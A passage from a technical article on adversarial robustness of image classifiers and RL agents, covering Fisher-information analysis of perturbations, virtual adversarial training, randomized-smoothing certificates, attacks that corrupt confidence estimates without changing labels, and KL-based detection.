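Let $p_i$ be the clean probability of class i. Expanding $\log p_i(x+\delta)$ around x to second order gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\,\delta^\top \sum_i p_i \nabla \log p_i \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Big(\sum_i p_i \nabla^2 \log p_i\Big)\, \delta$$

where all derivatives are with respect to the pixels. The first-order term vanishes. Each $p_i \nabla \log p_i$ equals $\nabla p_i$, and the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. This had to happen, since KL has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0.

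In the second-order term, $p_i \nabla^2 \log p_i$ equals $\nabla^2 p_i$ minus $p_i (\nabla \log p_i)(\nabla \log p_i)^\top$. The $\nabla^2 p_i$ also sum to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta \qquad \text{with} \qquad F = \sum_i p_i \,(\nabla \log p_i)(\nabla \log p_i)^\top$$

F is the Fisher information matrix. Statisticians usually compute it with respect to a model's parameters. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) computes it with respect to the input, because an attacker can change the image but not the trained weights.

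To first order, the quadratic form $\delta^\top F \delta$ is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each class weighted by its probability on the clean input.

### The most damaging direction

Under an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that maximises $\delta^\top F \delta$ points along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor.) The largest KL is therefore about $\lambda_1 \varepsilon^2 / 2$.

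Take an invented image with only two pixel values and a model with two classes. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the gap between the cat and dog logits has gradient (3, 4). With two classes, F is p(1 − p) times the product of this gradient with itself:

$$F = 0.09 \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 1.08 \\ 1.08 & 1.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 2.25. A change of length 0.1 along it gives a KL divergence of about 0.0113 nats. The other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), has eigenvalue 0 because a change in that direction doesn't affect the gap between the logits.

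A perturbation can go either way along an eigenvector. If the logits change linearly, one direction lowers the cat probability to 0.845, with an exact KL divergence of 0.0129 nats, and the other raises it to 0.937, with a divergence of 0.0099 nats. Zhao and colleagues try both directions and keep the one that increases the loss.

For K classes, F has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, that is nine out of 3,072, so moving along any of the other 3,063 eigenvectors has no second-order effect on the prediction. A perturbation of fixed length in a random direction therefore produces, on average, at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the worst-case KL. This is another reason random noise is a weak attack.

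Other norms lead to other worst cases. For two classes, the largest KL within an Lp budget is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \varepsilon^2\, \|\nabla (z_1 - z_2)\|_q^2$$

where the q-norm is the dual norm from the linear attack. With more classes, the best L1 perturbation changes only the value with the largest diagonal entry in F. Under L∞, the maximum lies at one of the $2^d$ corners of the cube, and finding the right corner is hard in general.

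### Virtual adversarial training

F is too large to store for most images. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it has about 23 billion entries. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector without storing the matrix. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by F, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the component along the leading eigenvector more than the rest, so the direction gradually turns towards that eigenvector.

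Virtual adversarial training uses this method to train classifiers when few images have labels. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced it, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) developed it further. In place of a missing label, the training uses the model's own prediction on the clean image. It then looks for the small L2 perturbation that most increases the KL divergence from that prediction, and penalises that divergence.

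Because the gradient of KL is zero at the original image, Miyato and colleagues compute it a tiny step away, at $\xi d$, where d is a random direction of length one and ξ is $10^{-6}$. Close to the image, the gradient of $r^\top F r/2$ is $Fr$. The gradient at $\xi d$ therefore points along $Fd$, and one backward pass through the network does the work of a matrix multiplication:

$$d \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\big\|\nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)\big|_{r=\xi d}\big\|_2}$$

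Multiplying the final d by ε gives the perturbation. In the two-value example, one step from (1, 0) gives (0.81, 1.08), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8). One step is enough because the other eigenvalue is zero.

A real network may need more steps, but Miyato and colleagues found that using more than one in training brought no substantial gain. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, their smaller network trained this way had a clean error rate of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% when they penalised the KL in random directions instead. On MNIST with 100 labels, the corresponding error rates were 1.36% and 6.81%.

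A direction good enough for training may still be poor for testing, because a tester wants the largest KL divergence within the distance budget. Zhao and colleagues use the eigenvector to attack a model, so they repeat the multiplication until the direction stops changing. This took about 48 seconds on ImageNet, or about 3 seconds when they sampled classes instead of summing over all 1,000.

### Where the approximation breaks down

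The quadratic formula ignores terms of third and higher order, as *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) shows in its version for model parameters. When the change is as large as in a real attack, these terms can matter as much as the quadratic one. The last section's attack moved a cat's logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 1.5 and 0. The table compares the exact KL with the quadratic approximation for a tenth, half and all of that change.

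| Share of the change in the logits | Exact KL | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| 100% | 0.338 | 0.169 |

The logits here change linearly with the pixels, so all the error comes from softmax. In a deep network, they change nonlinearly, which adds further error in either direction.

The KL estimate is least accurate for very confident models. If a two-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.999999, p(1 − p) is about one in a million and F is almost zero. A perturbation that makes the two classes equally likely has an estimated KL of about 0.0001 nats, but the true value is 0.693, about 7,000 times as large. Treating a small $\lambda_1$ as a sign of robustness is the same mistake as trusting an attack on a model with vanishing gradients.

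The derivation also requires the prediction to be twice differentiable, and Miyato and colleagues assume that it is almost everywhere. If a defence masks gradients by rounding pixel values, F is zero no matter how fragile the model is.

The rounding errors described in the last section can also distort power iteration. In the two-value example, a step of $10^{-6}$ changes the probabilities by at most $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is less than ten times the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.9.

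### Noise turns distance into a bound

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for larger perturbations, but only for a modified classifier. The modified classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call the original model the base classifier and the modified one the smoothed classifier.

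If an attacker changes x to x + δ, the whole cloud of noisy images moves by δ. The KL between the old cloud and the new one is the average, over noisy images u drawn around x, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{\|u-x-\delta\|_2^2 - \|u-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot(u-x)}{2\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

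The term with u − x disappears because the noise averages to zero. Swapping the two distributions gives the same result, which is unusual for KL divergence.

The base classifier then turns each noisy image into a label. According to the data processing inequality, no such step can increase the KL between two distributions. A label tells you less than the image it came from, so it can't make the two clouds easier to tell apart. For example, if someone merged "dog" and "frog" into one class, the KL for the last section's cat would fall slightly, from 0.338 to 0.337 nats. A classifier does the same on a huge scale, since it merges all the noisy images that get the same label. Therefore

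$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{votes at } x \,\|\, \text{votes at } x+\delta\big) \;\le\; \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The bound holds for every base classifier. With σ = 0.5, an L2 perturbation of 0.5 can produce a KL of at most 0.5 nats between the two sets of vote shares. The bound also implies that no eigenvalue of the vote shares' Fisher matrix can exceed $1/\sigma^2$, since a tiny step along the eigenvector of a larger one would break the bound. It does not cover the base classifier's softmax output on a single image, which can still change by any amount.

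### From the bound to a certified radius

Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy images "cat". To flip the vote, an attacker has to bring the shares at least to 50–50. With the attacked distribution first, the KL at the tie is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

which agrees with the label-change threshold from the last section. The noise provides at most $\|\delta\|_2^2/2\sigma^2$, so a flip requires

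$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \sigma\sqrt{2 \times 0.511} = 1.01\,\sigma$$

The certified radius is 1.01σ, meaning that no smaller perturbation can flip the vote. Putting the clean distribution first in the KL divergence lowers the threshold to 0.368 nats and the radius to 0.86σ. Both radii are valid because the KL divergence between the two Gaussians is the same in either order, so a tester should use the larger one.

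Cohen and colleagues prove a radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With two classes this is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, or 1.28σ for the cat.

To get there, they ask which base classifier would be worst for the defender. Of all classifiers that label at least 90% of the noisy copies of x "cat", which one labels the fewest copies of x + δ "cat"? By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, it is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its cat share at the attacked image is

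$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|_2$ reaches 1.28σ.

The KL argument is looser because it allows for labels preserving all the divergence between the two clouds, which no classifier can achieve with Gaussian noise. At a distance of 1.01σ, the divergence between the clouds is 0.511 nats, but even the worst classifier has a cat share of 61%, and the divergence between its two sets of votes is only 0.30 nats. The rest is lost because a label records which side of the boundary a noisy image fell on, but not how far from it.

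The certified radius of Cohen and colleagues can't be enlarged using only the vote shares at x, because for any larger perturbation δ, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different winning class at x + δ. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes their method as the tightest certification possible from the prediction probability alone. For a linear base classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

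### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the certificate is based on a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its share, and limit the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% per image. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

The sample size also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on the share is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify. Developers therefore train the base classifier on noisy images, but accuracy still falls. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

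The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close. An attacker who can't flip the vote within the certified radius may therefore still be able to make the classifier abstain by bringing the vote near a tie.

### What other divergences add

Other divergences can take the place of KL. Li and colleagues had used Rényi divergence in the same way, and *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derived certificates from several others, including total variation. The table gives the radii for two classes and Gaussian noise.

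| Basis of the certificate | Top class at 60% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean votes first | 0.20σ | 0.86σ | 1.13σ |
| KL, attacked votes first | 0.20σ | 1.01σ | 1.80σ |
| Rényi, attacked votes first, best order | 0.20σ | 1.03σ | 1.91σ |
| Total variation | 0.25σ | 1.05σ | 1.32σ |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25σ | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |

The total variation bound almost matches the exact result when the vote is close, as Hayes points out, but is weaker than the KL bound when the top class has nearly all the votes.

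*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) puts these certificates into one scheme. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio between two distributions, and KL is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. The tester first finds how far the attack can shift the noise distribution, measured by one or more f-divergences. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) restates the remaining step as a small optimisation problem, which finds the top class's smallest lead among all vote shares within those limits. If that lead is not negative, the prediction is certified.

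One gain is that the scheme can recover the exact answer. Hockey-stick divergence measures how much probability one distribution can place on any set of outcomes beyond β times what the other places there:

$$\mathrm{HS}_\beta(Q\,\|\,P) = \max_B \big[\,Q(B) - \beta P(B)\,\big] \quad \text{for } \beta \ge 1$$

For two Gaussian clouds 1.28σ apart, the hockey-stick divergence at β = 2.27 is 0.273. The dog share was 0.1 before the attack, so afterwards it is at most 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.5, which is a tie at the radius given by Cohen and colleagues. In effect, KL summarises the difference between the clouds in one number, whereas the hockey-stick divergences at every β describe all of it.

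Using a divergence other than KL also allows more kinds of noise. If the noise is uniform between −γ and γ, shifting the image by δ produces some noisy copies that had zero probability before the shift, so KL is infinite and gives no guarantee. Total variation is still at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\gamma)$. The cat vote can flip only if total variation reaches 0.4, so it is safe up to an L1 distance of 0.8γ.

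The scheme also works for attacks on more than the input. *CRFL* applies it to noise on a model's weights, where KL has a closed formula. Rose and Oprea use it for attackers who alter both the training images and the test image. In their setting, Rényi divergences are convenient because they add up over independent sources of noise, while hockey-stick divergences tend to give tighter certificates. On a task with only the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea still certify over 45% of predictions when 2% of the training images are altered, whereas an earlier method certified nothing useful once more than 0.5% were altered.

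### Which norms the guarantees cover

Gaussian noise gives a robustness guarantee within an L2 ball. The guarantee also holds within the L1 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the L2 ball, but Laplace or uniform noise is often better for L1. Noise that replaces pixel values at random gives L0 guarantees.

Certified radii are small for L∞ distance. A tester can convert an L2 radius to an L∞ radius by dividing it by √d, which is 388 for ImageNet. An L2 radius of 1 therefore protects against L∞ changes of up to 0.66/255, about a sixth of the customary 4/255. Hayes tried noise distributions suited to norms with a larger p and found that the certified radius still shrinks towards zero as p grows.

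Image size is less of a problem for L2 than it might seem. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so an image with four times as many pixels per side can tolerate about four times the noise level σ.

### Certified radii in 2025 and 2026

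Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen a lot since 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) is part of a line of work that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classifying. The table compares one result from this paper with those of Cohen and colleagues, who chose the best σ for each radius.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Diffusion-denoised smoothing |
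|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | not listed | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% |

Certified accuracy drops to zero because a given σ and sample size cap the radius that can be certified. A larger σ would certify some images at a radius of 2.0 but would lower accuracy at smaller radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by not using the same noise level for every image.

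For L1, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The method is also nearly ten times as fast, but it estimates the effect of the noise by treating the network as locally linear. Sampling gives a guarantee with a known error rate for any network, whereas this certificate is only as reliable as the linear approximation. Deep networks are far from linear over the range of noise that large radii require.

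## When is KL divergence more informative than accuracy?

Accuracy depends only on the predicted label, which can flip when the KL divergence is small and stay the same when it is large. If an attack changes a two-class prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted label flips, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If it changes (0.99, 0.01) to (0.51, 0.49), the predicted label stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.62 nats, more than 700 times as large.

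Which change does more harm depends on how people use the output. The flip matters to someone who reads only the label. Someone who acts on the probability would hardly notice it, but would treat 0.99 very differently from 0.51.

### An attack that leaves accuracy unchanged

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces an attack that damages a model's confidence estimates without changing any label. Its example is a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could make the model confident about applicants who will default. A lender that monitors accuracy would notice an ordinary attack but not this one.

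In this attack, called ACE, the attacker computes the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the pixels of each image. The attacker then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers this probability if the model's label is correct, or raises it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the model's label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt changes the label.

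A white-box attacker takes the gradient from the target model. In their black-box test, Galil and El-Yaniv took the gradient from ten other networks and used the target model only to look up its labels.

To measure the damage, they used a risk-coverage curve. Suppose a user accepts only the predictions above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions that the user accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 95% accuracy, accepting the most confident 80% of predictions reduced the error rate to about 0.5%. The curve plots selective risk at every coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average:

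$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident predictions}}{k}$$

AURC depends only on accuracy and on how the model ranks its predictions by confidence. Two other scores use the probabilities themselves. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p_y$, the cross-entropy with the correct label. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label t:

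$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(p_i(x_n) - t_{n,i}\big)^2$$

It is 0 for a certain, correct prediction and 2 for a certain, wrong one. NLL has no upper limit. Lower is better for all three scores.

The table gives the results for ResNet50, a common image classifier, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

| Attack | ε | Accuracy | AURC | NLL | Brier |
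|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 0.963 | 0.336 |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 76.01% | 141.9 | 1.308 | 0.474 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 76.01% | 436.9 | 2.615 | 0.652 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 76.01% | 456.6 | 2.494 | 0.656 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 76.01% | 555.4 | 3.237 | 0.718 |

At 76.01% accuracy, AURC would be about 240 if confidence were unrelated to correctness, about 31 if every correct prediction ranked above every wrong one, and about 582 if that order were reversed. The black-box attack at ε = 0.005 therefore made ranking by confidence worse than ranking at random, and the white-box attack brought it close to the worst possible ranking. On another network, EfficientNetB0, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong after the white-box attack.

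In the black-box test at ε = 0.005, the effective perturbation size was 0.0034 because ACE reduces ε whenever a label changes. This is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, so an attacker who had to submit ordinary image files would have to round the changes.

Other ways of estimating confidence also failed under attack. For an average over five ResNet50 networks, the black-box attack at 0.005 raised AURC from 63.8 to 279.1, a smaller increase than for a single network. SelectiveNet, which has a separate output for deciding which images to reject, had an error rate of 0.67% on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted. White-box attacks raised this to about 8%.

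The main obstacle for an attacker is that ACE requires the correct label of each image. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to supply it. An attacker may not need the label, for instance if the goal is to raise confidence in every loan approval.

### What KL would have registered

Galil and El-Yaniv did not report the KL between clean and attacked predictions. It would have been positive for every image whose probabilities changed, but it would not have shown whether the change was harmful.

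In this hypothetical example, a two-class model labels four of five images correctly. The table compares an ACE-style attack with a harmless change that divides all the logits by four.

| | Clean | After the attack | Logits divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in four correct labels | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.68, 0.63, 0.59, 0.55 |
| Confidence in one wrong label | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
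| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AURC × 1,000 | 40 | 457 | 40 |
| NLL | 0.331 | 0.730 | 0.544 |
| Brier score | 0.201 | 0.495 | 0.355 |
| Mean KL from clean, in nats | 0 | 0.116 | 0.115 |

The two changes have almost the same mean KL. The attack moves the wrong prediction from last place to first, while dividing the logits leaves the ranking intact. (That second change is harmless only to someone who uses the ranking. It makes the probabilities themselves less accurate, as NLL and the Brier score show.)

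The ranking of predictions by confidence can also change when KL is tiny. If a correct prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.89 and a wrong one rises from 0.89 to 0.90, they swap places, each with a KL of about 0.0005 nats. KL is still more informative than accuracy about an attack like ACE, but a tester who has labels should also report AURC.

### Raising or lowering every confidence

Attackers who don't know the correct labels can still raise or lower all of a model's confidences. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) distinguish these two attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. An underconfidence attack lowers the model's confidence in every prediction, so a doctor who checks uncertain tumour scans would have far more to check. An overconfidence attack hides real uncertainty, so police monitoring a crowd might trust a count that bad lighting has made too low.

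They implemented only the overconfidence attack, on CIFAR-10 networks at L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Some of these networks estimate uncertainty from how much several predictions for the same image differ. The most effective attack raised the probability of the class the model already predicted. Pushing towards a wrong class was less efficient at small budgets, because the image first has to cross the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. The attacks designed only to reduce uncertainty did not lower accuracy.

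In another test, the researchers mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the model had not learned. Without an attack, the model was more uncertain about the unfamiliar images, so a user could reject them. When the attacker perturbed those images strongly enough, the model became more certain about them than about the familiar ones, so the user would have rejected the wrong group. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found a similar effect in a much smaller network with two layers of ten units, where an L2 perturbation of 0.5 almost erased the difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar images.

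*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) studied attacks that raise or lower confidence, an ACE-style attack, and one that gives each image a random confidence target. Existing defences and some new ones had significant limitations. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It notes that even minimal gradient-based changes often flip these networks' predicted labels, so keeping the labels fixed requires a different attack.

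Adversarial training might help, since it makes predictions change less. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 and saw no significant gain, but their figures are more mixed. In the white-box test at ε = 0.0005, AURC rose to 144.7 for the adversarially trained model and 291.5 for the ordinary one. At ε = 0.005, both were above 550.

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues ran a broader test on 23 RobustBench models. For each image, they used PGD to find the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could produce within the usual budget. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. The average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across the CIFAR-10 models, excluding one whose gradients are unreliable, and from 1.35 to 2.27 across the ImageNet models.

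Robust accuracy predicted this gap poorly. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable gap had a robust accuracy of 52.48%, and the one with the largest had 63.89%. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, and prove a version of this for an idealised two-class problem. Their experiment supports the claim less directly, because none of the 23 models was trained in the ordinary way.

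They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual score, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_s - \text{confidence}_s\,\big|$$

where $n_s$ is the number of predictions in group s. If 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, that group's error is 0.2. Ledda and colleagues dropped the absolute value, so that a positive score means underconfidence and a negative one overconfidence. (Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but their results follow this convention.) Errors of opposite sign can cancel in this version.

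Most of the robust models were already underconfident, so the overconfidence attack often improved their calibration. It brought the signed error closer to zero for 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models. For the most accurate CIFAR-10 model under attack, the error fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Measuring KL divergence from the clean prediction would have meant treating each of these improvements as harm.

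### When probabilities feed a decision

Suppose a hospital accepts a model's diagnosis when its confidence is at least 0.80 and otherwise asks a doctor. Accuracy does not show whether an attack has moved patients across that line, but KL can rule it out. Treating all the other diagnoses as one class can't increase the KL, so moving a confidence of 0.95 down to 0.80 takes at least

$$0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.80} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.20} = 0.094 \text{ nats}$$

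in the clean-to-attacked order. If the measured KL is lower, the diagnosis is still above the threshold. When the threshold is known in advance, though, it is simpler to count how many predictions cross it. KL is more useful when different users will set different thresholds or when nobody has chosen one yet.

A calibration score is more useful than KL divergence if the threshold stands for an error rate. The hospital may have chosen 0.80 because it expects at least 80% of the accepted diagnoses to be correct. KL from the clean prediction can't show whether this is still true, or whether it was true before the attack. ECE can if correct labels are available. AURC is better than ECE if the hospital accepts a fixed share of cases, starting with the most confident.

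Ordinary attacks can damage calibration as well as accuracy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* measured the entropy of CLIP's predictions on 16 datasets and found that attacks lowered it on most of them. The model became more certain as it became less accurate, so a confidence threshold would miss many of the errors. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports both accuracy and NLL for the same reason. Its adversarially trained model looked robust under standard attacks but did worse when the attack targeted entropy.

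A proof that the label cannot change gives no protection here either. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) therefore bounds the Brier score, in a version that uses only the top class's confidence. If a method guarantees that the confidence on image n stays between $l_n$ and $u_n$, and that the label stays the same, the worst possible score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big)$$

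In the worst case, a model has the lowest possible confidence in its correct predictions and the highest in its wrong ones. ACE is designed to cause this. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards guarantees about this worst case for medical images, with a separate bound for each confidence group, and works on an already trained model.

Accuracy is enough when the system acts only on the top label and all errors are about equally bad. For example, a machine that sends each parcel to the highest-scoring destination will send it to the same place whether that destination scores 0.51 or 0.99.

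### When correct labels are missing

A tester can compute KL divergence on any unlabelled images because it compares only the model's predictions on the clean and attacked versions, whereas accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE all require correct labels. This is useful for medical scans, where each label may take an expert's time.

A tester without ground-truth labels can compute KL divergence, and can also count how often the attack changes the predicted label. If the application uses only the predicted label, this rate of change is easier to interpret than KL. If the model is accurate on clean images, the rate is also close to the attack success rate.

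Neither statistic measures whether the clean prediction was right, so a useless model can score well (see the next section). A small labelled sample may be more useful than a large unlabelled one. With 400 labelled images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious loss of accuracy. Measuring calibration requires a larger sample because each confidence group must contain enough images.

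Computing KL divergence also requires the clean version of each input. A tester who creates the perturbations has the clean version, but the operator of a live system has only the inputs the system receives, which may already be perturbed.

### When the output is itself a distribution

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives a probability for each action. There is often no single correct action to compare with, so accuracy has no obvious meaning. (The same is true of a language model's next word, which a later section covers.)

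Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied an attacker who changes what the agent observes but not the real situation. A car might receive a false GPS position and drive into a wall. If s is the true state and ŝ is an observation that the attacker is allowed to substitute, they prove that

$$\text{largest loss of value} \;\le\; \alpha \max_{s,\hat{s}} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}$$

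Value is the total expected reward, with later rewards counting for less at a rate set by the discount factor γ. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and π is the policy. Total variation is hard to compute for most policies, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL bound from Pinsker's inequality and penalise the KL during training.

The bound is too loose to serve as a practical guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. Values can differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if total variation is below about 0.01. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only when KL is below about 0.0002 nats. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to keep the policy stable than as an estimate of lost reward.

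For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the policy is often a bell curve around an average action μ. If the perturbation moves the average but not the spread Σ, the KL is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu_{\hat{s}} - \mu_s)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_{\hat{s}} - \mu_s)$$

Suppose an attack moves the average force from 0.2 to 0.5. The KL is 4.5 nats if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.5 nats if it is 0.3. The same shift gives a smaller KL when the agent's actions already vary more. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, any change gives an infinite KL, and the distance between the two actions is a better measure.

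Zhang and colleagues also use KL to attack the agent. Their maximal action difference attack searches for the observation that changes the action distribution most. Unlike many earlier attacks, it doesn't need a critic, a network that estimates future reward. This is useful because the available critic may be unsuitable. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same attack and adds random noise at every step. The noise moves the search away from the original observation, where the gradient of KL is zero.

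A large KL divergence does not always reduce an agent's reward. Driving around an obstacle on the left may be as good as driving around it on the right, while a small change in steering beside a cliff may be disastrous. The final test of an agent should therefore be its reward under attack, and KL should be used to find the states where its behaviour is unstable. A calibration score is useful only if the agent also predicts something that can be checked, such as the chance of a collision. The share of unchanged actions, the nearest equivalent of accuracy, is enough when the agent has only a few distinct actions and always takes the top-scoring one.

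### Before any label flips

KL divergence can show gradual changes in a model's output probabilities before an image crosses the decision boundary and accuracy changes. A developer could therefore use it to compare two versions of a model at perturbation budgets too small to cause many errors.

A mean KL of 0.02 nats is hard to judge without a baseline. One possible baseline is the KL caused by harmless changes, such as mild image compression. If an attack of similar size causes a much larger KL, the model is sensitive to the attack even if accuracy has not fallen yet. Once the attack budget is large enough to flip many predicted labels, robust accuracy is usually enough to compare the models.

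This comparison cannot detect some kinds of drift. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the images within each class look the same. Suppose developers train a classifier on scans from patients, half of whom are ill, and it gives one scan an 80% probability of illness. In a clinic where only 10% of patients are ill, the correct probability for the same scan is about 31%. The classifier still predicts 80%, so the KL divergence is zero, but the prediction is now badly overconfident. Only a calibration score computed with labels from the new clinic would reveal this.

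### When a detector compares predictions

A live system has no clean copy of an attacked image, but it can make a substitute. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt images, without requiring the images to look alike. Rebuilding an attacked image tends to remove the adversarial pattern, which changes the classifier's prediction, and the system flags the image if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms on normal images.

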